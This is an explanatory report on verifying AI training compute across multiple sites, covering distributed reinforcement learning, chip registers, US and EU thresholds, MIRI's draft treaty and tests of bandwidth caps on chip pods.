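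Reinforcement learning is easy to split between two groups of chips. One group runs the current model to produce attempts and sends them to the other, the trainer, which does the backward pass, updates the model and returns the new parameters. Scoring the attempts often needs only ordinary processors running tests. Jiang (2026), in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, points out that only the trainer needs a fast internal network connecting all its chips, because the groups producing attempts don't exchange anything with each other. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveys 16 open-source libraries that produce attempts and train the model on separate chips.

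### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with chips that strangers contributed over the internet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training runs on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The tasks were 285,000 math and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Contributors produced attempts at these problems, a trusted cluster trained the model on the attempts, and separate validators checked that contributors had run the right model.

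In each round, contributors made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in all. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, less a penalty for missing a requested length. The trainer then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. In its simplest form, the comparison is

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the 16 attempts

Ignoring the length penalty, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal, so the software requested more attempts until it had a full batch with nonzero advantages.

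After each round, the trainer sent contributors the whole 62-gigabyte model through a chain of relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Contributors sent back much less data. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, all 4,096 would total about 80 megabytes at 2 bytes per token.

The trainer didn't wait for the exchange to finish. Contributors worked with parameters two rounds old, and in an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm. Each round took the trainer about 22 minutes, and the next attempts were usually ready by then, so distance slowed the run very little.

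The gains were modest. Compared with QwQ-32B, the new model scored 2.2 points higher on one math test, 1.7 higher on a coding test and 1.9 lower on a test of following instructions, and its scores on two other tests barely changed. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. The run is better evidence that the logistics work than that the training produces a stronger model.

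An inspector at one contributor's machine would have found an ordinary program for running a language model. The machine's downloads of 62 gigabytes about every half hour, or three terabytes a day, would have been the sign that it was taking part in training.

### Smaller updates and larger models

Developers have since made those downloads much smaller. The trainer keeps each parameter in high precision, but the chips producing attempts use a rounded copy. Near a value of 1, neighboring numbers in a common 16-bit format are about 0.008 apart, while a typical update in Jiang's example is 0.000003. Most updates are therefore too small to change the rounded value. According to Jiang, about 99 percent of the rounded values stay the same from one step to the next, so the trainer can send only those that changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient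 Distributed RL* (2026) tested this method over the public internet. The method reproduces the rounded copy exactly. The explanation for why so few values change depends on the optimizer, and Jiang considers it an open question whether the same holds for Muon, a newer optimizer.

In an example from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full model takes up 1,024 gibibytes and the average update 20.3. A site receiving one such update every 20 minutes would need about 145 megabits per second of bandwidth, less than a hundredth of what Decoupled DiLoCo would need for a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps. Each site needs to be sent only one copy. In a test between data centers, *TensorHub* (2026) sent the parameters across once, and the other machines copied them locally.

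Cursor used this approach for Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters. The training job used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Fireworks AI produced the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of model changes to commercial cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them from there. The clusters had no direct connection to the trainer, so an inspector who traced the network connections from one of them would have reached only the storage provider.

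Cognition, another coding company, has also trained a model this way. The program note for *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (Baronio, 2026) describes sending compressed updates across data centers. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a 3-trillion-parameter model at a scale of 10,000 AI chips, though not necessarily at several sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published comparable accounts of where they produce their attempts. Microsoft lists reinforcement learning among the workloads it can move between sites.

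### Serving customers or producing training data

If an operator says its site only answers customers, inspectors can't confirm this from chip activity. A site that only produces attempts never does an update, so its power draw lacks the dip that Gargiulo and Kulp's probe relied on. A detector fitted to permitted work, like Kimpson's, probably wouldn't flag anything unfamiliar either. NVIDIA (2026) promotes its Dynamo serving software for producing attempts, and Fireworks AI says that a client with its own trainer still uses "a normal inference deployment" with a few additions.

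The same chip can do both jobs at once. *ROSE* (2026) describes a system that produces attempts on GPUs that are serving customers, using the capacity the customers leave idle while keeping response times within agreed limits. A large developer could have substantial idle capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half its compute to serve users. A tenth of that half, running at 10 percent utilization, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

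Inspectors could check whether a site's outputs go to customers, as answers do, or to a trainer, as reinforcement learning attempts must. The text of the attempts is small enough to pass for routine logs, but the trainer often uses other data too. Composer 2 sends each token through only a few of its experts, and the inference software reported which experts it used so that the trainer could use the same ones. For a model built like Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, this record would take about 350 bytes per token, compared with 2 for the token itself. Customers have no use for the record, so finding it leaving a site would be good evidence of training. A cheater could leave it out, but the training updates would be noisier.

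Checking the weights (the model's parameters) is a better test. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights in memory at random times. Even a tiny update would change the fingerprint, however well the operator hid the download. The fingerprint would also have to cover any adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that a developer can train without changing the main model. An operator who claimed only to be serving customers would find it very hard to explain weights that changed every 20 minutes.

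Inspectors could borrow a method from Prime Intellect's validators. Each contributor's software recorded a compact summary of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slowed the software by about 1 percent. A validator with the same weights could then check an answer up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced it. At a customer-service site, this could confirm that sampled answers came from the declared model, though it wouldn't show who had asked for them.

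Repeated requests may reveal reinforcement learning, which routinely sends an identical task 16 times, something customers seldom do. NVIDIA's software saves work by processing the shared text once. However, a developer with 16 sites could send one attempt to each. Training tasks may also look like genuine customer requests. Cursor, for example, deliberately makes its training tasks resemble real sessions and runs them with a copy of its product's software. Inspectors would do better to compare the tokens a site generated with the tokens customers received, and to contact a sample of those customers. This would require access to private requests, which many operators would refuse.

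Sometimes a site is both serving customers and helping to train a model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains on its customers' reactions to the model's work, such as whether they keep its edits. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from real use, and the company can release a new version every five hours. The requests are genuine and the answers go to paying users, so an inspector who saw the weights change several times a day couldn't infer that the customers were fake. An agreement that allowed serving but banned training would have to ban learning from the answers, which happens away from the inspected site.

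### Inspecting only the trainer

The trainer is an excellent place to prove the presence claim. Attempts don't improve a model until a trainer uses them, and the trainer does the backward pass and update, which power sensors can recognize. Its records may also cover the entire run. Cursor's trainer tracks each attempt from start to finish, and in Jiang's design every attempt comes back labeled with the version of the model that produced it. Inspectors with reliable access to these records could add up the work of all the sites without inspecting the ones that produce attempts.

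To rule out a reinforcement learning run, inspectors would have to be sure no trainer existed anywhere, and a trainer can be small. Salesforce says that asynchronous systems, which produce attempts and train at the same time, typically give the trainer only about 20 percent of the GPUs. In INTELLECT-2, contributors used about 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer, so the trainer used 18 percent of the total. At that ratio, the trainer for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would do 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could finish in 100 days with about 5,300 H100s at 40 percent utilization, which would draw a little over 6 megawatts. At 20 percent utilization, it would need twice as many H100s.

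Memory sets a lower limit. The full state of a trillion-parameter run, 16 terabytes, fits in 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Suppose the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Composer 2 does, and the chips reach 10 percent utilization. In 100 days, they could train on about

200 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.1 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ÷ (6 × 32 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is 9 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, from about three racks of chips. A real trainer would need some spare memory, but it could still fit in a room. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system in which one data center GPU does the training and Apple computers produce the attempts, presumably for a much smaller model.

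The trainer's share of compute may fall further. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that harder tasks will produce fewer useful attempts, and that developers will therefore spend even more of their compute searching for them. A developer can also split the trainer itself between sites, using low-communication methods like those for pre-training.

The trainer also doesn't have to run at the same time as the other sites. Lambert's outline of how DeepSeek trained its R1 model includes a stage of ordinary training on selected attempts. A site could produce attempts in March, and a trainer in another country could use them in September. Old attempts are less useful for reinforcement learning, but finding no trainer running in March wouldn't show that they were harmless.

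### What a threshold should count

A rule that counted only updates would leave out most of the compute. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a developer could use 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total before the updates alone reached 10²⁶. The developer would also have an incentive to shift more work into producing attempts. The rule should therefore also count the compute used to produce attempts, including those the trainer discards, since the developer had to produce them to find the useful ones.

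A rule based on training compute also has to specify how to count operations. By the usual approximation, producing a token takes 2 operations per parameter and learning from it takes 6, so if the trainer used every attempt once, producing the attempts would be only a quarter of the total. INTELLECT-2's ratio of producing attempts to learning from them was 4.5 to 1. To reach that ratio by this method, it would have had to discard more than nine tokens in ten, so the ratio probably reflects the capacity of the chips rather than useful operations. For a run with 10²⁶ FLOP of updates, producing the attempts would add 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if useful operations are counted and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if chip capacity is counted at INTELLECT-2's ratio.

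Counting customer conversations used for training would be a small burden by comparison. If Cursor trained a model the size of Composer 2 on 5 billion tokens every five hours, generating the answers and training on them would together take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, less than 1 percent of a 10²⁶ threshold. Excluding these conversations from the count would give developers a reason to label their training tasks as customer service.

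Scoring with language models should also count, because developers rely on it heavily for tasks without a checkable answer, according to Lambert. Safety monitoring should be excluded, because counting it would penalize developers for watching their models more closely. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring models' reasoning adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

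The hardest case for site-by-site verification is a recent method that Lambert says DeepSeek, Nvidia and others use. The developer trains several specialist models separately with reinforcement learning, then trains one final model to imitate them all. Ten specialists at ten sites could each use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without exchanging any data during their runs. Each would be below California's threshold, but together they would contribute five times that threshold to the final model. To count this compute, inspectors would need a record of which models the final one was trained to imitate.

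## Finding every site and every chip

Inspectors can add up the computing used in a training run spread over ten sites only if they know about all ten. In October 2023, the US government ordered companies to report their largest computing clusters, which could have become an official list of the sites that matter most. However, the order's definition of a cluster would have treated the sites in a multi-site run as separate and unconnected.

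### A rule written for one data center

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report where their large clusters were and how much computing power each one had. The order (Federal Register, 2023) describes such a cluster as "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter". The machines had to be connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second and have a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed in the 16-bit format, or half as many in the faster 8-bit format.

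The links could pass through other machines, so several connected data centers might have counted as one cluster under the network test alone, but the words "single datacenter" ruled that out. A developer that trained one model on 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 sites would have had no clusters to report, because each site would have had at most a tenth of the reportable speed. Microsoft's Atlanta site is about 15 times over the limit by Epoch AI's latest estimate, so the order would have covered it. But Microsoft would have reported its Wisconsin site as a separate cluster, and the order didn't require companies to report links between clusters.

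The order separately required developers to report on the training of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), wherever the chips were. Splitting a run across sites didn't remove this duty, but the government would have had to take the developer's word for the total, because twenty small sites would have produced no cluster reports to compare it with.

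The order also used the single-site wording in a provision about foreign customers. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a sufficiently large model. Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a large cluster in a single data center. A foreign customer could have trained the same model across two data centers without being covered by the rule.

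The Commerce Department dropped the words about a single data center when it proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), defines a cluster by its speed, again 10²⁰ operations per second, and by links of more than 300 gigabits per second. It is unclear whether two distant sites would have counted as one cluster. The proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", which may not include long-distance fiber, while the department's explanation of the definition refers only to "networking". Even on the broader reading, two sites linked at 17 gigabits per second, roughly what Decoupled DiLoCo would need for a trillion-parameter model, would have been separate clusters.

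Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on their large clusters and training runs, including those planned for the next six months. The department expected the rules to cover at most 15 companies. The proposal was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, but four months later the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked that order.

### Laws that count the whole model

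The main compute thresholds in force today apply to the total compute used to train a model, so a developer that splits a run across 20 sites has the same duties as one that uses a single campus. According to Rahman's summary, the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

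Limiting a model's total compute is a better rule than limiting the size of a cluster, but it is harder to check. An inspector can check a cluster limit in one building by counting chips and tracing cables. To check a limit on total compute, a regulator needs records from every site that contributed, or has to trust the developer's own total. Penalties may do little to prevent misreporting. Under SB 53 they reach $1 million, which is unlikely to deter a developer willing to use 70 million H100-hours, enough for about 10²⁶ FLOP, on a secret run.

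The two kinds of rule would work best together. A list of clusters would give regulators an independent figure for how much computing a developer could have done, and they could compare it with the runs the developer declares.

### The best public map

Epoch AI has used public evidence to list 99 large AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these data centers held 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

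Epoch AI often first learns of a site from news stories, company announcements or social media. For example, after the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings, and compared them with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers look for a combination of features that warehouses and factories lack: large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

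The researchers can then estimate the size of a site from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The method depends on recognizing the equipment correctly. At Fairwater's Wisconsin site, they at first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. They estimate the number of chips from the power, using data on which chips the owner was buying at the time.

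In November 2025, Epoch AI tracked 13 large US sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, it tracked 86 sites with 44 percent, according to its *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since then have raised the estimate by only two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the world's stock of chips also grew during that time, but it suggests that most of the remaining compute is at smaller or more obscure sites.

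Epoch AI put the world's stock of compute at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in November 2025. Even if the stock has not grown since then and the list covers 79 percent of it, the top of the interval, about 3 million H100-equivalents would be at unlisted sites. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would need about 1 percent of them.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its list of data centers has gaps. Many sites below 100 megawatts are absent, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Other sites may be missing because some local governments don't put permits online. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, but they may be missed because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. The list also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, because Epoch AI concentrates on newer buildings designed for AI.

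Epoch AI may not know who is using the chips even at a site it has measured well, because cloud companies often keep rental agreements secret. Its map is therefore much better at showing how much computing power a place has than how much a particular developer has. An absence claim about OpenAI or Anthropic depends on knowing how much the developer has.

One advantage of satellite images over company statements and permits is that the developer doesn't supply them. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends them as one layer of verification for future AI agreements. Its author also contributed to Epoch AI's project, so the study isn't a fully independent test of the method.

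### Why the largest sites are the easiest to find

A large cloud company can hardly build a data center without leaving public evidence. It clears land, connects to the grid and usually installs diesel generators, which normally require an air-quality permit. Local newspapers cover the project, and the company or its contractors may publish details. Cloud companies also reuse building designs, which is how Epoch AI recognized Amazon's site in Mississippi. Rahman goes further, saying that developers can't hide frontier-scale data centers.

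This is probably true of a site large enough for today's biggest training runs, but a run can be well over a legal threshold and still be fairly small. At about 1.2 kilowatts per H100, including supporting equipment, the 29,000 H100s needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would draw about 35 megawatts. Even with all of them in one building, the site could be smaller than those Epoch AI covers well.

Splitting the run makes the sites even harder to find. In Scher and Thiergart's example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites, each site would draw about 6 megawatts, compared with an average of 159 megawatts for the sites on Epoch AI's list, and would need about a fifth of the cooling that one of Google's towers in Omaha provides. If the operator puts the chips in an existing building, satellite images won't show any land clearing or construction, and a government that wants to keep the site secret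 won't publish the permits.

### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips first

If 20 small sites can train one model together, inspectors have to find every one of them. Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide the sites. AI chips don't look very distinctive, some use ordinary air cooling, and a government could disguise the additional cooling equipment. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should rely mainly on tracking AI chips and use the search for data centers as a supplement.

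Finding enough electricity wouldn't be much harder. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so computing that took 6 megawatts would need a little over 2 megawatts two years later.

A list of data centers would also include many buildings that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data centers' power, though that share has probably fallen since. They also objected that some data centers run classified government networks and that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors in, which still applies. Inspectors who did get in would be looking for AI chips anyway.

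Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories needed to make the chips at fewer than 20. Monitors could record chips as they leave the factory and follow them through each sale.

Factory records would provide something that a list of sites lacks, which is a known total:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips found − chips confirmed destroyed

A list of data centers can't show whether any are missing, because nobody knows how many there should be. But if factories have made 15 million chips and inspectors can account for only 14 million, the inspectors know that a million are missing, even if they have no idea where to look. Epoch AI estimates its own coverage in a similar way, by comparing the compute at the sites it tracks with estimates of total chip sales.

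The count would have to be extremely accurate, though. The 29,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run are about 0.2 percent of a world stock of 15 million. A register that accounted for 99 percent of the stock would leave 150,000 unexplained, enough for five such runs at once. Smuggling, scrapped chips and record-keeping mistakes could plausibly add up to 1 percent. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether declarations of material and facilities are complete.

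A complete register would show where all the chips were, but it wouldn't prove that no forbidden run was taking place, because a developer could use registered chips for one. Inspectors would still have to account for the work at every registered site. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, but they think a focus on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where the regulator doesn't face a hostile government.

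### Keeping a chip register accurate

The simplest way to keep a register accurate is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they agreed to grant access. A register would also make a visit to a single site more useful. Inspectors who found unregistered chips would know the register was incomplete, and if registered chips were missing, the operator might have moved them to an undeclared site.

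The chips could also report their own locations. In the version Rahman describes, a server at a known place sends a chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key. If the answer arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers can narrow down the area. This could confirm that a chip hasn't gone to another continent, but probably not that it is still in the declared building. Scher and Thiergart worry mainly that someone could steal the key and use it to fake the chip's location.

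If many chips stopped responding at once, the authorities would have reason to investigate. But current chips don't have this feature, and Rahman says many can't be given it because they lack the necessary firmware. Older chips would therefore remain a gap for as long as they were useful, because a developer could use them to supplement registered ones.

### Registration above 16 H100s

MIRI has proposed a much stricter system than any government has proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans until developers can make it safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and any further training of existing models that uses more than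 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. It would also monitor every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The computing threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single unregistered cluster couldn't realistically break the main ban. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in only 18 days, so smaller runs could easily go ahead without the required approval.

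As written, the treaty's definition of a cluster covers multi-site runs well. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Two sites training one model are therefore a single cluster, however far apart they are.

At low data rates, though, inspectors would have to show that the sites work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the operator of one site could claim that its chips were a small independent cluster. The wording makes the run illegal, but inspectors would still need to find the other sites.

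### What the treaty would cost

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the registration rule would affect few individuals. But a university department or small company with three standard eight-GPU servers in one building would fall under the treaty. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have required an estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year from all new respondents combined.

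Under the treaty, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to provide supervised access to its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices, but an American company would still have to let Chinese officials examine its methods, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak.

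The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually make the cluster limit meaningless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after a year and to less than one after three years to keep the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and possibly unworkable. Scher and colleagues instead propose banning research that advances general AI capabilities and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

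These measures would have serious drawbacks even if they worked. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. They concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the US lead, burden industry and financial markets, and create powers that a government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable and don't expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence in time. A government that doubts either claim has little reason to accept them.

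Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to increase trust. A chip register could be an early step, since owners would have to reveal how many chips they have and where they are, but not their code. It would also help enforce much higher thresholds, such as California's. But the locations of military chips would be a difficult subject for the United States and China.

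Delaying a chip register also creates more work, because governments may later have to find any chip sold before the register exists. Scher and colleagues reject the idea of registering only new chips and letting them gradually outnumber the old ones, because the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters. A million old chips are just as useful to someone breaking the rules when the world has 100 million chips as when it has 15 million.

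### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman found that determined developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each group of chips too small to require registration under any proposed rule. The finding comes from a simulator fitted mostly to much smaller experiments, so it is least certain for the largest runs. Rahman considers the general conclusion reliable and recommends four countermeasures, which he rates as follows.

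| Countermeasure | Effectiveness against companies and other non-state groups | Effectiveness against governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections on demand | Medium | Medium | Low |

A register is especially useful against a distributed run because such a run needs more chips for the same result, and the developer would have to keep them all off the register. Buying so many chips also leaves financial records. Rahman suggests that authorities look for large orders split into small purchases, much as banks look for customers who split up deposits to avoid reporting rules.

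The original MIRI treaty counted only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay under the speed limit and still hold a large model. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Its April 2026 summary says the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret run, while Rahman's full paper puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both say it forces the developer to use about five times as many sites.

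Running more sites also takes more technicians, any of whom might report the run. Rahman proposes offering money and legal protection to those who report unauthorized runs, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to illegal chip exports. Such a program would do less against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to collect a reward.

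Inspections on demand could prove that a tip is true, and searching even one suspected site might produce evidence that leads to others. But because some training methods keep working when a site drops out, Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. Inspecting one site at a time would also give operators at the others time to destroy evidence.

In MIRI's summary, Rahman concludes that these methods together would make a secret run "highly unlikely" to stay secret. Rahman's ratings in the paper are more cautious, with no single measure rated above "medium" against a government, but Rahman argues there that a government would have to defeat all of them at once. The argument is plausible, since a measure that increases the number of sites gives whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to expose the run. However, the simulator models the cost of a secret run and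 doesn't estimate the probability of catching one.

The draft treaty may also make inspections on demand harder than MIRI's summary suggests. The summary says the United States and China could each carry them out. But Article III requires approval from an executive council that initially consists of those two countries and makes proactive decisions by consensus. Read literally, the article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites.

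## Checking the traffic: bandwidth limits and recorded workloads

Inspectors can use a chip register to find out where the chips are, but not what they are computing. However, chips that train a model together have to exchange data. Inspectors could cap the data that a group of chips exchanges with anything outside the group, so that it can't usefully join a larger training run. Alternatively, they could record the data and check the records later.

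### Capping a pod of chips

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center's chips into pods of about 128. Chips inside a pod could exchange data at 400 gigabits per second or more, while a switch would limit traffic between the pod and everything outside it to about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors would check the switch and the cables, and cameras would monitor both between visits. Nobody would need to see the operator's code, data or model. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, because a hidden link as fast as a 5G phone connection could be enough for some kinds of distributed training.

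An interconnect limit like this lets inspectors determine on site whether a group of chips can take part in a larger run. Without caps, a site that inspectors have cleared could still be doing a twentieth of a frontier run. If every pod has a working cap, the site's chips can't contribute much to a run anywhere, and inspectors can establish this without finding the other sites.

Scher and Thiergart based the cap on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. With ordinary data parallelism, each pod must send its 810-gigabyte gradient every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. If the same pod served customers, it would need at most about 85 kilobytes per second, because text is tiny compared with a gradient. They then assumed that low-communication methods could make the exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Training would still need 13.1 megabytes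 per second, so a cap of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second would slow it about a hundredfold.

That 10,000-fold allowance still looks generous. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges each part of the model every 24 steps and can send 4 bits per value instead of 16, which together reduce the data sent by a factor of 96. With 500 steps between exchanges and the same 4-bit values, the factor would be 2,000.

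Inspectors can combine their findings from individual pods to show that there is no forbidden run only if they cover every pod and no pod is large enough to complete such a run alone. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s would take about 63 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and six years to reach 10²⁵. But they would reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 229 days, so pods would have to be smaller under that treaty. A 9,216-chip Google Ironwood superpod would be much too large to count as a single pod, since it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 136 days at the same utilization.

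Inspectors don't have to open every pod on every visit. If a fraction *p* of the pods have a disabled cap and inspectors check *k* pods at random, their chance of finding at least one is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

To do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a cheater needs about 29,000 H100s, or 227 uncapped pods. If the owner has a million H100s, those pods are 2.9 percent of the total, and 100 random checks would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The cameras matter because this calculation assumes that the operator can't restore the caps before the inspectors arrive.

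Even when bandwidth caps work, a pod can still contribute to a training run. A million capped H100s, each training at a hundredth of its normal pace, would equal 10,000 uncapped ones, which could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. But the capped chips would be split into roughly 7,800 separate groups. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run on 10,000 groups needs about six times the compute, so this one would probably take several years. The owner would also have to explain why a million expensive chips were idle nearly all the time.

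### The July 2026 test

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and measured the traffic between them. Scher supervised the project, so the test isn't independent of the original proposal.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
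| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | almost none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second |
| Generating images | up to about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating text | about 0.01 megabytes per second |

Video generation also stayed below 1 megabyte per second, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their alert at that rate. A second alert went off if the machines exchanged more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

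DiLoCo reduced the total traffic about a hundredfold, from more than 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes, but the traffic still triggered the alert. At 2 bytes per parameter, one exchange of the 8-billion-parameter model being trained is 16 gigabytes, or eight times the hourly allowance. If 1 megabyte per second had been a hard cap instead of an alert, that exchange would have taken almost four and a half hours.

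The hourly total matters because the monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, and an operator could time short bursts to fall between readings. The total would also help against Streaming DiLoCo, which avoids such bursts, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. The test used four GPUs and small models, whereas serving one model in a production cluster can involve dozens of GPUs on many machines, with more traffic between them. The monitoring software also ran on the inspected party's machines, so a dishonest operator could easily have faked the readings. A real system would need hardware that the operator can't alter unnoticed, such as Scher and Thiergart's switch.

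Loading a model also requires exceeding the cap, since Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 1 megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing fast transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these transfers to exchange updates, but at Llama's training speed a pod would take about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 used in the DiLoCo tests. Inspectors could also block outgoing data during the transfers, since loading a model requires only incoming data.

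### Why one cap for a whole site doesn't work

Capping bandwidth on the cables leaving a data center would be much simpler than capping it for hundreds of pods inside. But customer traffic grows with the number of chips, while the traffic a site needs for joint training depends mostly on the size of the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU serving a large model handles up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At 2 bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, for example, 100,000 GPUs serving customers would exchange about 2 gigabytes (16 gigabits) per second with the outside world. Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 17 gigabits per second to train a trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps. A site-wide cap high enough for the customers would therefore also allow the training run.

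The table extends the illustration to smaller groups, assuming that each group exchanges one full set of updates.

| GPUs in the group | Serving customers | Low-communication training | Training traffic ÷ serving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.4 MB/s | 2.1 GB/s | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 20 MB/s | 2.1 GB/s | about 100 |
| 10,000 | 200 MB/s | 2.1 GB/s | about 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 GB/s | 2.1 GB/s | about 1 |

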